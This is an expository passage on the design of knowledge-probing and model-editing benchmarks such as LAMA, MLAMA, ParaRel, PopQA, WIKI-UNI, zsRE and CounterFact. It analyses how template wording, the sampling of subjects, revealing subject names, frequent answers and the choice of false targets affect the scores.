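Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, list several LAMA templates whose wording doesn't suit all the subjects they are used for. The jurisdiction template, "[X] is a legal term in [Y]", makes no sense when [X] is a parliament or a flag. "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" has to cover both a person's beliefs and the religion a temple is dedicated to. "[X] consists of [Y]" is used for water and hydrogen, but also for the G20 and Italy.

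Semenov and Sennrich found that a template can suit one type of model but not another. In "[X] is a ___ by profession", the gap comes before the end, so a causal model would have to answer before reading "by profession". For this and other reasons, they used only 15 of the 41 relations in their main experiment.

They mainly studied MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages. Its makers had translated the templates and the names separately and then combined them. This causes few problems in English, where "was born" is the same for everybody. In Russian, Czech, Ukrainian and Croatian, the verb has to agree with the person's gender, but MLAMA always uses the masculine form. All its sentences about women's births and deaths in these four languages are therefore ungrammatical, including the Russian one about the birth of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

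Semenov and Sennrich compared these prompts with versions in which Google Translate had translated each complete English sentence. They had Llama 2, a causal model with 7 billion parameters, rank the correct object against up to 50 wrong ones, and counted how often the correct one came first.

| Language | MLAMA's templates | Whole sentences translated |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% |
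| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

Grammar explains only part of this. Google Translate sometimes gave the model extra help by adding a clarification, such as that an ambiguous title belonged to a film, and sometimes corrected a mistranslation. MLAMA's Czech template for *capital* used "kapitál", which means financial capital. With the right word, the score for naming a country's capital rose from 52% to 89%.

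The evidence on grammatical gender itself is mixed. For births and deaths of women, the Google translations usually had the correct verb form, but the score rose from 37.5% to 59.1% in Czech and fell from 31.1% to 24.6% in Ukrainian. The groups were small. The Croatian data, for instance, had only 261 facts for both relations combined, including those about men. MLAMA's creators had also corrected the German, Hindi and Japanese templates by hand and reported only small effects.

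### Searching for better wordings

Jiang and colleagues suspected that handwritten templates can miss facts that a model learned from differently worded sentences. To find alternatives, they collected Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a known fact and extracted the words that connected them. They also translated templates into German and back, which often changes the wording slightly. They then tested the candidates on Wikidata facts that did not overlap with LAMA and used the best ones on LAMA itself.

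| Wording | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| At least one template gives the right answer | 52.6% | 56.1% |

The last row is a ceiling that a tester could reach only by knowing in advance which template would work for each fact.

Small changes to a template's wording could raise accuracy by more than 10 points. For the position someone plays in a sport, replacing "in" with "at" in "[X] plays in [Y] position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points. For country of origin, changing "was created in" to "was made in" added 10.8 points. Replacing "is a subclass of" with the more ordinary "is a type of" added 22.7 points.

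But some of the highest-scoring templates no longer express the relation. The largest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]", although most religious people have not converted. For place of death, "[X] died at his home in [Y]" did better than "[X] died in [Y]", even though it adds a claim that is often false. Such templates may help because they resemble sentences in the training text or lead the model towards common answers.

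Jiang and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts every distinct answer equally, so a model gains little from repeatedly getting one common answer right. The best combination improved BERT-base by 3.8 points on this measure, from 22.8% to 26.6%, compared with 8.5 points on the ordinary measure. Some of the gain on the ordinary measure therefore seems to come from common answers. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers tuned the weights for the ordinary measure.

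The improvements carried over between models. Weights tuned on BERT-large gave BERT-base a score of 40.1%, slightly higher than its own weights did, so the gains from the new wordings did not come only from the quirks of one model. They could still have come from regularities in the facts, since every model was tested on the same ones.

### How often the answer changes with the wording

Petroni and colleagues first tested how much wording affects a model's predictions in the LAMA paper. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences that T-REx had matched to each fact, hid the object and compared how each model ranked it across the ten sentences. The rankings varied least for the two BERT models and the version of ELMo trained on Wikipedia. These models were also the most likely to have seen the sentences in training, and the test left out facts with fewer than ten matched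 sentences, so the results probably understate how much wording affects the models.

ParaRel is a better test because its paraphrases are not tied to particular sentences. Elazar and colleagues took every pair of templates for a relation and checked whether the model gave the same answer for the same subject. BERT-large did so for 61.1% of pairs, the highest figure among the models they tested, and RoBERTa-large for 56.3%. The test allowed only objects recorded for the relation as answers, which made agreement easier.

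One example is Adriaan Pauw, who was born in Amsterdam. BERT-large gave the correct answer for "[X] was born in [Y]", but Madagascar for "[X] is native to [Y]" and Luxembourg for "[X] is a [Y]-born person". "Native to" often describes animals and plants, which may be why it led to Madagascar. Agreement also varied between relations, at 92% for *capital of* and 44% for *owned by*.

A model's apparent knowledge depends on how many of these wordings it has to get right:

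| Requirement | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Always the most common object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with every template | 29.5% | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| Right with LAMA's template | 48.1% | 43.2% | 23.1% |
| Right with at least one template | 65.7% | 60.1% | 23.2% |

If a fact counts only when the answer is right with every template, RoBERTa-large scores lower than a program that always gives the same answer. That program is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score is not evidence of knowledge. Elazar and colleagues saw this when they trained BERT-base further to give matching answers. When they left out the usual training on filling in missing words, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they included it, consistency rose to 64.0% and accuracy improved slightly.

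### Prompts that learn the answers

Instead of choosing between sentences, a tester can train a prompt to produce correct answers. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, searches the model's vocabulary for the tokens that work best. Its prompt for citizenship includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) dropped the requirement to use words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts those numbers directly without changing the model's own parameters. For each relation, they trained the prompt on 800 facts that do not appear in LAMA and used another 200 to monitor the training.

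These results are for BERT-base. The last column covers a harder subset of LAMA, from which Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose subject's name helps with the answer.

| Prompt | All relations | *Capital* and *capital of* | Without helpful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common object | 22.0% | 1.8% | 23.8% |
| LAMA's template | 31.1% | 68.0% | 21.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single template | 34.1% | 65.0% | 28.7% |
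| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt, starting from LAMA's template | 48.6% | 59.6% | 38.4% |

OptiPrompt raised the overall score by 17.5 points, but Zhong and colleagues doubted that BERT had contained all those extra facts in an accessible form. A prompt could learn patterns shared by the training and test facts, even though no fact appeared in both sets.

To measure how much those patterns reveal, Zhong and colleagues trained two simple programs on the same facts without using a language model. One always gave the most common answer in the training data and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other learned which words in a subject's name tend to go with which answers, and scored 24.6%. It reached 59.6% on *member of*, apparently by learning to answer "FIFA" for any subject with "football" in its name, and 62.0% on *manufacturer*, because a product's name can include its maker's,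 as in "Chevrolet Impala".

They then tested whether trained prompts pick up such patterns in practice by training prompts for a network built like BERT but with random parameters. This network contains no facts, so any correct answers would have to come from the prompts' training. The prompts still produced a non-trivial number of correct answers.

This explains only part of the gain. Zhong and colleagues separated the facts that these control experiments could predict from those they could not, and OptiPrompt did better than the earlier methods on both groups. It seems to learn more from the training data and to retrieve more facts from BERT. A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), adds that prompts may improve by becoming more like the text the model was trained on. It recommends looking for methods that keep the improvement but produce prompts people can read.

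For the two relations about capitals, LAMA's handwritten templates did better than all the alternatives. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for capitals and that they are hard to find by automatic search.

### Is LAMA's score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues argue that LAMA measures a lower bound on the factual knowledge in a model. They had found better wordings for some relations, so a model may contain facts that their templates fail to retrieve. They compare a template to a relation's identifier in a database. If the database stores a fact under "works-For" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the accuracy is zero even though the fact is there.

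Jiang and colleagues' results support half of this argument. Some handwritten templates were plainly poor, and a model that fails with one of them may well succeed with another. But the score is a lower bound only if the correct answers also reflect knowledge. The comparison with a database doesn't hold here, because a database returns nothing when it receives the wrong identifier, while a language model always ranks some answer first. That answer can be right because it is common or because the subject's name suggests it.

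With LAMA's templates, BERT-base scored 31.1% on all the facts but 21.8% after questions with names that hinted at the answer were removed, two points less than it would have got by always giving the most common object. The drop means that the 31.1% could overstate as well as understate what the model knows. It doesn't equal the number of guesses, because a model may know a fact that it could also have guessed.

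Trained prompts further weaken the claim that a score is a lower bound on what the model knows. Researchers adopted them to raise that bound, but the score can include answers stored in the prompt during training. This objection does not apply to LAMA's original templates, which nobody had trained on similar facts. It applies less strongly to Jiang and colleagues' templates. Jiang and colleagues used known facts to select them, but choosing among ordinary phrases leaves much less room to store answers than adjusting thousands of numbers does.

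The claim also depends on what counts as knowing a fact. In the ParaRel test, BERT-large answered 48.1% of the facts correctly with LAMA's templates, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with every wording. The 48.1% figure is too low by Petroni and colleagues' definition, which requires one correct completion, but too high if a model has to be right whatever the wording.

Even a true lower bound would be a poor basis for comparing models, because one model's knowledge may exceed its bound by much more than another's. BERT-large scored only 1.2 points more than BERT-base with LAMA's templates, but 5.3 points more with the best single template that Jiang and colleagues found for each model. They also tested ERNIE, a model of similar size to BERT-base that has extra information about entities. Its lead over BERT-base grew from one point with the handwritten templates to 4.2 points with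 the best combination of templates.

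## Sampling the subjects

For most relations, Wikidata has far more triples than a test needs, so the builder takes a sample. The sample determines how well known the subjects are, how often a subject's name hints at the answer, and how often the same answer recurs. The last two can let a model score well without knowing the facts.

### Random samples from T-REx

For LAMA, Petroni and colleagues took at most 1,000 facts per relation from T-REx. They don't describe controlling for how famous the subjects are.

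In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues sampled in much the same way for EntityQuestions, a dataset with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". They chose 24 relations with more than 2,000 T-REx triples each, excluding those with few possible answers, such as gender, then randomly drew up to 1,000 facts per relation. The test set has 22,075 questions, according to *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024), or about 920 per relation.

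*When Not to Trust Language Models*, which tested models on EntityQuestions as well as PopQA, describes the EntityQuestions questions differently, as a sample from Wikidata based on how often Wikipedia pages link to each subject. Sciavolino and colleagues themselves describe using link counts in a separate analysis of three relations. For each relation, they ranked all the Wikidata triples by the number of links to the subject and divided them into eight groups with roughly equal total links, so the top group has a few famous subjects and the bottom group has many obscure ones. They then sampled up to 1,000 triples from each group.

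"Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers" tested retrievers, the programs that find passages to answer questions from. DPR, which compares learned representations of questions and passages, did well on the most-linked subjects but much worse on rarer ones. BM25, which matches words, was less affected by how heavily linked a subject was. On the main set's birthplace questions, BM25 found a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results 75.3% of the time, compared with 25.4% for DPR.

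A random sample has few famous subjects because most subjects are obscure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that EntityQuestions was mostly about less popular subjects. LAMA drew its facts from the same source by a similar method, so most of its subjects are probably not famous either, although its choice of relations and its single-token rule could have changed the proportion of famous ones.

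### PopQA's sampling rule

A plain random sample of Wikidata would have given PopQA too few famous subjects to compare with the obscure ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes a rule that favours subjects whose names are common in web text. A triple enters the dataset only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

Here f is the frequency of the subject's names in an 800 MB random sample of C4, a large collection of web pages. R is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The right-hand side is a threshold that ranges from about 0.0025 when R is 0 to about 7.4 when R is 1.

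To find a triple's chance of inclusion, take the natural logarithm of both sides and solve for R:

ln f > 8R − 6, so R < (ln f + 6) / 8

Since R is uniform, the chance that it falls below this value is the value itself, limited to the range 0 to 1. A subject with f = 1 has a 75% chance of inclusion, because ln 1 is 0 and 6/8 is 0.75. Inclusion is certain once ln f reaches 2, when f is about 7.4.

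It is unclear whether f is a raw count. The paper calls it the "exact match term frequency", which most naturally means the number of times the names occur. But with a raw count, three-quarters of the random draws would set a threshold below one, and a single mention would clear all of them. Most of the formula's range would then make no difference. If f is instead a rate, such as mentions per 100 MB, the rule rises more gradually:

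| Mentions in the 800 MB sample | Chance if f is the raw count | Chance if f is mentions per 100 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 49% |
| 2 | 84% | 58% |
| 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The rate per 100 MB is only an illustration. The public code doesn't settle the question, because *Adaptive Retrieval* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) released the finished dataset and the programs for testing models on it, but not the program that drew the sample.

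On either reading, the rule excludes any subject with no mentions in the sample of web text. The PopQA paper describes the benchmark's questions as covering the "long tail", the very large number of subjects that people rarely discuss, but the rule leaves out the most rarely discussed of them.

It also makes the inclusion of rare subjects depend heavily on chance. Suppose someone's name occurs on average once in every 8 GB of C4. An 800 MB sample has about one chance in ten of containing it, so with a raw count the person's overall chance of inclusion is about 7%. A different sample of C4 would have produced a different set of obscure people.

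The rule counts occurrences of a name, and many names are ambiguous. PopQA includes questions about the director of *Black* (an Indian film), the genre of *Unknown* (a fantasy magazine) and the country of Pierre (the capital of South Dakota), but most occurrences of "Black" or "Unknown" on the web refer to something else. Even obscure subjects with such names would pass the rule easily, so PopQA probably has more ambiguous names than a plain random sample would.

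Sampling for a relation stops once it has 2,000 triples. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, so at most seven of its 16 relations can have reached that limit. The others must have run out of suitable triples or stopped for a reason the paper doesn't give. The code in *Adaptive Retrieval* averages over questions, so larger relations have more weight, unlike in LAMA.

### Results by page views

Web mentions determine which subjects enter PopQA, but Mallen and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure popularity in their analysis. The subject of the example record in their documentation is George Rankin, a politician whose page had 142 views. A subject whose name is an ordinary word could have many web mentions but few page views.

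The main results of *When Not to Trust Language Models* are now mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2022 or earlier. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, they scored 19% and 16%, so they must have scored about 41% and 29% on the rest. GPT-3 therefore led by around 12 points on the better-known subjects and only three on the least known.

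The paper concludes that increasing model size mainly improves recall of facts about popular subjects, and that models of a practical size would still miss most facts about unpopular ones. The comparison between these two models is uneven because only GPT-Neo received solved examples. But accuracy on unpopular subjects also changed little between smaller and larger models that all received examples.

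PopQA's loose matching rule may have inflated some of these figures. For George Rankin's occupation, Mallen and colleagues' list of accepted answers includes "pol", a short form of "politician", so "police officer" would count as correct.

Li's 2026 benchmark has 200 questions at each of seven levels of obscurity. To choose subjects for the Wikidata questions, Li divided the candidates into quarters by Wikipedia views. This guarantees some subjects at every level of popularity, whereas PopQA's rule only makes famous subjects more likely. Li also added a detail such as a year or country to questions that name an entity, to make clear which one was meant.

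Li's scores rise with model size, which suggests that larger models know more about obscure subjects, though Li's filtering may exaggerate the pattern. But Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

Li found that asking a language model to write obscure questions was a poor substitute for sampling from a database. About 82% of the questions that GPT-5 proposed fell into the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty Li asked for.

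| Set | Source of facts | How the builder drew them | Limit per relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, T-REx part | T-REx | Sample with no control for fame | 1,000 |
| EntityQuestions | T-REx | Random sample | 1,000 |
| PopQA | Wikidata | Random sample that favours names common on the web | 2,000 |
| Li's Wikidata questions | Wikidata | Sample from each quarter of page views | None stated |

### Names that reveal the answer

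LAMA's sample includes "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", where the answer is Fiat. A model can get this right by copying a word from the question. Other names give weaker hints, such as an Italian-sounding name that suggests a person's native language is Italian.

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates the second kind with BERT's answers about five French-speaking actors. BERT correctly answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Given the four wrong answers, the correct one is little evidence that BERT knew anything about Marais.

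To measure the effect, they removed questions with revealing names from LAMA and called the result LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They used two filters:

1. The string filter removes a question if the subject's name contains the answer, ignoring capitals. This affected 12% of all the questions, but 81% for manufacturer, 75% for *named after* and 73% for country of jurisdiction.
2. The person-name filter applies to birthplace, place of death, citizenship, native language and languages spoken. For a question about language, a program takes each part of the person's name and has BERT complete "[X] is a common name in the following language: ___". If the recorded answer is among BERT's top three for any part, the program removes the question. For the other relations, the prompt has "city" or "country" in place of "language". This filter removed 63% of the questions about languages spoken, 58%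 of those about native language and 56% of those about citizenship.

The table shows average P@1 on the T-REx and Google-RE parts of LAMA combined. E-BERT-replace is a version of BERT-base that receives a numerical representation of the subject, learned from Wikipedia, instead of the subject's name.

| Model | All questions | After the string filter | After both filters (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
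| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| E-BERT-replace | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

Most of BERT's loss comes from the simpler string filter. The removed questions seem to have been easy mainly because of their wording, since the score of E-BERT-replace, which isn't given the names, hardly changed. If the filters had just happened to remove easy facts, such as those about famous people, its score would probably have dropped too.

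The person-name filter may overstate how much BERT relies on names, because it uses BERT's associations to decide which questions to remove. It also removes questions that BERT could have answered without the clue in the name. A model with different associations would get clues from different names, and some of those would remain in LAMA-UHN.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found similar clues in the subject names of EntityQuestions, where one question asks for the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce" and the answer is Marseille. Many questions with such clues have obscure subjects, which helped models do well on the least popular subjects of the *capital* relation. They also did well on the most popular subjects, but worse on those in between. A researcher who didn't notice the clues might conclude that the models remembered facts about obscure cantons.

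A name can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Asked what country Pierre is in, GPT-3 answered France.

### Answers that come up too often

A random sample of facts keeps the proportions of its source, so a source with many French speakers will produce a sample with many too. French is the answer to more than half of LAMA's native-language questions, so a model that tends to answer "French" will do well on them even if it has no information about the people.

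Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how common this is. On average, the five most frequent answers for a LAMA relation cover 48% of its facts. They then built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations in which every answer within a relation occurs equally often:

1. They sampled 50,000 Wikidata triples per relation with single-token objects and kept those whose object was in the model's vocabulary.
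2. They grouped each relation's triples by object and found the median group size.
3. They cut larger groups down to the median at random and deleted smaller groups.

WIKI-UNI balances the number of subjects for each answer in a relation, but leaves out the rarest answers. Suppose a birthplace relation covers five places, with 400, 90, 40, 12 and 3 people born in them. The median is 40, so the method keeps 40 people from each of the first three places and drops the other two. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

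| Share of each relation's facts, on average | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the most common answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Facts with one of the five most common answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts for which BERT-large gave one of its five favourite answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Facts that BERT-large got right | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT's answers were nearly as concentrated on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA, although the correct answers were spread far more evenly. For more than half of the relations, the correlation between its answers on the two datasets was above 0.8. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the frequencies of its answers rose and fell together exactly.)

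Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that BERT had to complete "___ was born in ___". The probabilities it gave to possible answers still resembled the distribution of its answers when the subjects were included, with a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. Cao and colleagues call BERT's method "guided guessing", in which the template suggests the likely answers and the subject only moderately influences the choice.

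This helps explain why some unsuitable templates score well. For the relation about where someone worked, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0% on LAMA and "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%. The second template doesn't mention work, but it leads BERT towards the right cities. With the subject hidden, BERT's distribution of answers was much closer to LAMA's for this template than for the first.

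Cao and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that BERT's good results on LAMA come mainly from templates that happen to suit the distribution of answers. Always giving the most common answer would score 22.0% on LAMA, 8.3 points below BERT-large, and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, 14.8 points below. Balancing the answers in WIKI-UNI lowered BERT's score but increased its lead over this kind of guessing, so BERT must have used some information about the subjects. Some of that information may have come from clues in the subjects' names, which WIKI-UNI doesn't remove.

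The fall from 30.4% to 16.5% may also have other causes. WIKI-UNI's facts come straight from Wikidata, without LAMA's matching to Wikipedia text, and probably include more obscure subjects. Taking a balanced sample from T-REx would separate the effect of common answers from that of obscure subjects.

A later study, *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024), tried answering the questions using only the preferences a template creates. This had limited influence on WIKI-UNI, as expected from its even distribution. The study also found that these preferences can hide a model's knowledge. In one example, a model gave the correct religion, Muslim, only after the researchers corrected for the template's bias.

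### Answering LAMA with word vectors

In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) tested whether a much simpler method could match BERT on LAMA. They used fastText, which learns one fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary and gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. To answer a question, the method compares the subject's vector with the vector of every object recorded for the relation and chooses the closest. For "Paris is the capital of ___", it chooses the country whose vector is closest to that of Paris.

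The method receives only the subject and a list of possible answers, not the template or the relation. If the lists of possible birthplaces and places of death were identical, it would give the same answer to both questions about a person. Dufter and colleagues limited BERT to the same lists to make the comparison fair.

| Method | Vocabulary | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common object | – | 22.0% | 23.7% |
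| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| fastText with BERT's vocabulary | 30,000 | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| fastText with a larger vocabulary | 1 million | 41.2% | 33.4% |

With the larger vocabulary, fastText did slightly better than BERT on LAMA, and its lead grew on LAMA-UHN. Its answers were also more varied, covering 119 of the average relation's 151 possible objects, compared with 85 for BERT. When Dufter and colleagues removed the questions whose answer was the most common object, BERT's score fell to 35.7% and fastText's rose to 42.5%. BERT therefore depended partly on a few common answers in a way that fastText did not.

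This suggests that a model can answer many LAMA questions from a general association between two names, without representing how they are related. It doesn't prove that BERT works this way, since two methods can get similar scores in different ways.

The comparison also leaves out BERT's ability to work out from an ordinary cloze prompt whether the answer should be a city, a language or a company. fastText gets this information from the lists of possible answers. BERT also does better when the vocabularies are the same size, because it can combine the pieces of a long name, while fastText only averages their vectors.

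## Choosing false answers for editing tests

A probe needs only true facts and prompts about them, but a test of model editing also needs a new answer for each fact, because an edit has to change something. If the target answer for the Eiffel Tower's location were Paris, an editing method that did nothing would usually pass.

The new answer also affects how hard the edit is. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 40%, London 35% and Rome 1%. A slight change to the model could put London first, but putting Rome first would take a much larger one.

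### Turning zsRE's questions into edit requests

zsRE became an editing test when De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, used it to evaluate KnowledgeEditor, a network that predicts how to change another model's parameters. They preferred zsRE to better-known question sets because people had written several versions of its questions. This let them check whether an edit survived a change of wording.

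They trained BART, a language model with 139 million parameters, to answer the questions from memory, and it got 22.1% exactly right. Because they were not studying unseen relations, they reshuffled the data so that the training and test sets had the same mix of relations.

Each edit request has a question, the answer BART currently gives, and an alternative answer it should give after the edit. The current answer doesn't have to be true. In one example, BART answers "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia, and the edit changes this to "Windhoek".

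De Cao and colleagues took the alternative answers from BART because writing one for every question by hand would have been slow. They used beam search, which builds several likely answers token by token and ranks them, and kept all but the top one. They wanted plausible replacements, such as another person when the question asks for a head of state, and the lower-ranked answers are usually, though not always, of the right type.

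BART answered almost 78% of the questions wrong, so many of these edits must replace one wrong answer with another. Others happen to correct a mistake, and some replace a right answer with a wrong one, but a single success rate covers all three kinds of edit.

Only about 30% of the questions have a paraphrase written by a person. De Cao and colleagues made more by translating questions into German and back, and kept a paraphrase only if BART gave it the same answer as the original question. This removes bad translations, but it also removes good paraphrases that BART already answered differently. An edit is probably least likely to affect BART's answers to those.

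Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, reused these questions to test their editing method, MEND. They also took the new answers from the top predictions of a BART model trained on zsRE. One sample edit changes the birthplace of the writer Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley, California, to Addis Ababa. They argue that a made-up answer like this still tests whether a method can change a person's birthplace.

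They add that people checked the alternatives by hand. De Cao and colleagues do not mention this check in their own description of the step, so it is unclear how many answers of the wrong type remain.

### A lookup table that passes the test

Mitchell and colleagues also tried a very simple editor that does not change the model's parameters. It stores the new answer with the model's internal representation of the question. When a later question has a similar enough representation, the editor returns the stored answer instead of the model's own.

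On zsRE, this cache succeeded more than 99% of the time and MEND 98%, and both reduced accuracy on other questions by only 0.2 points. But the cache depended on a well-chosen similarity threshold. When Mitchell and colleagues doubled it, accuracy on other questions fell by 22 points. On a harder version of zsRE, the cache succeeded 32% of the time and MEND 66%.

A high score on the standard zsRE test is therefore weak evidence that an edit has changed a stored fact. It may show only that the method can match a short question to a slight rewording of it.

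### Answers the model already finds likely

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, objected to taking the new answers from BART's own beam search. BART already assigns these answers a relatively high probability, so an edit has relatively little to change. Hase and colleagues argued that earlier studies had overestimated how well editing methods work.

They tested this with SLAG, their retrained version of KnowledgeEditor, on a BART model that answers zsRE questions:

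| New answer | Success on the edited question | Success on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer from BART's beam search | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| The recorded correct answer | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The difference is about three points, which is modest, although the failure rate on the edited question roughly doubles, from 2.6% to 5.5%.

The objection applies less directly to Mitchell and colleagues' edits of T5 models, which had up to 11 billion parameters, because the new answers came from BART rather than from the model being edited. A T5 model may well also assign those answers a high probability.

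Hase and colleagues proposed testing editors only on questions the model gets wrong, with the correct answer as the target. This is closer to what most people would want from an editor, and nobody has to invent false answers. But the correct answer may already be the model's close second choice, as Florence was when BERT predicted Rome as Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace. The proposal also excludes facts the model already gets right, so it can't test whether a method can overwrite correct answers.

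Meng and colleagues cite this objection as a reason for building CounterFact, but they responded to it by using false answers to which a model assigns low probability.

### How CounterFact draws its false objects

Meng and colleagues choose each record's false object by taking a weighted sample from all of ParaRel's triples with the same relation. They don't explain the weights, but the most natural reading is that an object's chance depends on how many triples contain it. If 30 of the triples about location had London as their object and one had Bergen, London would then be 30 times as likely to become the false answer.

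Meng and colleagues use the Eiffel Tower to explain how they build a record. If the draw produced Rome, the record would include:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Eiffel Tower |
| Relation | City location |
| True object | Paris |
| False object | Rome |
| Prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" |

The prompt comes from one of ParaRel's templates for the relation. The editing method receives the prompt and the false object, "Rome", and changes the model so that it completes the prompt with "Rome".

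When the false answer is drawn from the same relation, a city normally replaces a city and a language replaces a language. This avoids absurd edits, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to "French", and nobody has to check the types by hand. It also favours familiar names, which a model can easily produce.

The draw does not guarantee that the new object is false. For religion, it could replace "Christian" with "Christianity" and leave the meaning unchanged. For occupation, it could pick another job that the person really had. Meng and colleagues describe no check for these. Such cases are probably a small minority, because most relations have dozens of possible objects and few of them would be true of any one subject.

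### The Efficacy Score

The Efficacy Score is the share of records in which the edited model finds the false object more probable than the true one:

Efficacy Score = share of records with P(false object) > P(true object)

A related measure, Efficacy Magnitude, is the average of P(false object) − P(true object). If an edited model gives Rome (the false object) 50% and Paris (the true object) 10%, the edit counts as a success and adds a difference of 40 percentage points to the average.

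The Efficacy Score compares only the probabilities of the new and original answers. Suppose an edit is meant to change "Paris" to "Rome", and the edited model gives London 30%, Rome 4% and Paris 3%. The edit counts as a success because Rome is ahead of Paris, even though the model would most likely answer "London". zsRE's rule is stricter in this respect because the new answer must be the model's top choice.

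The comparison gives a clear result even when several completions are reasonable, such as "the French capital" or the name of a district, so the tester doesn't have to decide which to accept.

### What unedited models score

Meng and colleagues also calculated the Efficacy Score before making any edits. That score would have been close to zero if the models had known all the facts.

| Unedited model | Parameters | Efficacy Score | Efficacy Magnitude |
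|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 334 million | 25.0% | −3.3 points |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 23.9% | −4.0 points |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 22.2% | −4.8 points |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 16.3% | −7.2 points |

Before editing, GPT-2 XL scored the false object above the true one in more than a fifth of CounterFact's records. Meng and colleagues describe their false facts as starting with low scores compared to the true ones, which is right on average but not for every record. They evidently did not limit CounterFact to facts that the models already got right.

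The share of unknown facts is probably larger than 22.2%. If the draw follows ParaRel's frequencies, the true and false objects come from the same distribution, and a model that ignored the subject would rank the false one higher about half the time. A model that guessed on 44% of the records and ranked the true object higher on the rest would get GPT-2 XL's score. For GPT-J, the figure is 33%. These are rough estimates, because a model can also have partial information, such as a person's nationality but not their birthplace.

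The sizes of the probabilities also suggest that GPT-2 XL had learned many of the facts only weakly, if at all. On the prompts it completed correctly in the causal tracing experiment, the correct object's probability averaged 27.0%. Across the CounterFact test records, the true object's probability exceeded the false one's by an average of only 4.8 percentage points.

The baseline matters when interpreting editing methods' scores. Knowledge Neurons, which changes a small number of units in the model, scored 28.7% on GPT-2 XL. That is only 6.5 points higher than the score with no edit, so it doesn't mean that editing succeeded on more than a quarter of the records.

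The figure 22.2% also appears in Meng and colleagues' zsRE results, but there it is how often GPT-2 XL gave the required answer before any editing. Meng and colleagues say that the statements to be inserted are factual, so they seem to have used zsRE's recorded answers instead of BART's alternatives.

Editing a fact that a model doesn't know differs from editing one it knows. When Hase and colleagues reworded zsRE questions, BART repeated its answer 92% of the time if the original answer was right, but only 61% of the time if it was wrong. When a model has no settled answer, an edit adds a fact and overwrites little.

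It is less clear whether this makes the edit easier. On zsRE, Hase and colleagues found that edited answers held up under rewording no matter how unstable the model's answers had been before the edit. On a second set of Wikidata facts, the edited answers agreed across 90% of paraphrases when the model had previously been fully consistent and 77% when it had been fully inconsistent. So the mix of known and unknown facts in a benchmark can affect its results, and CounterFact's overall scores combine both kinds of fact.

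### Fakepedia's choice of known facts

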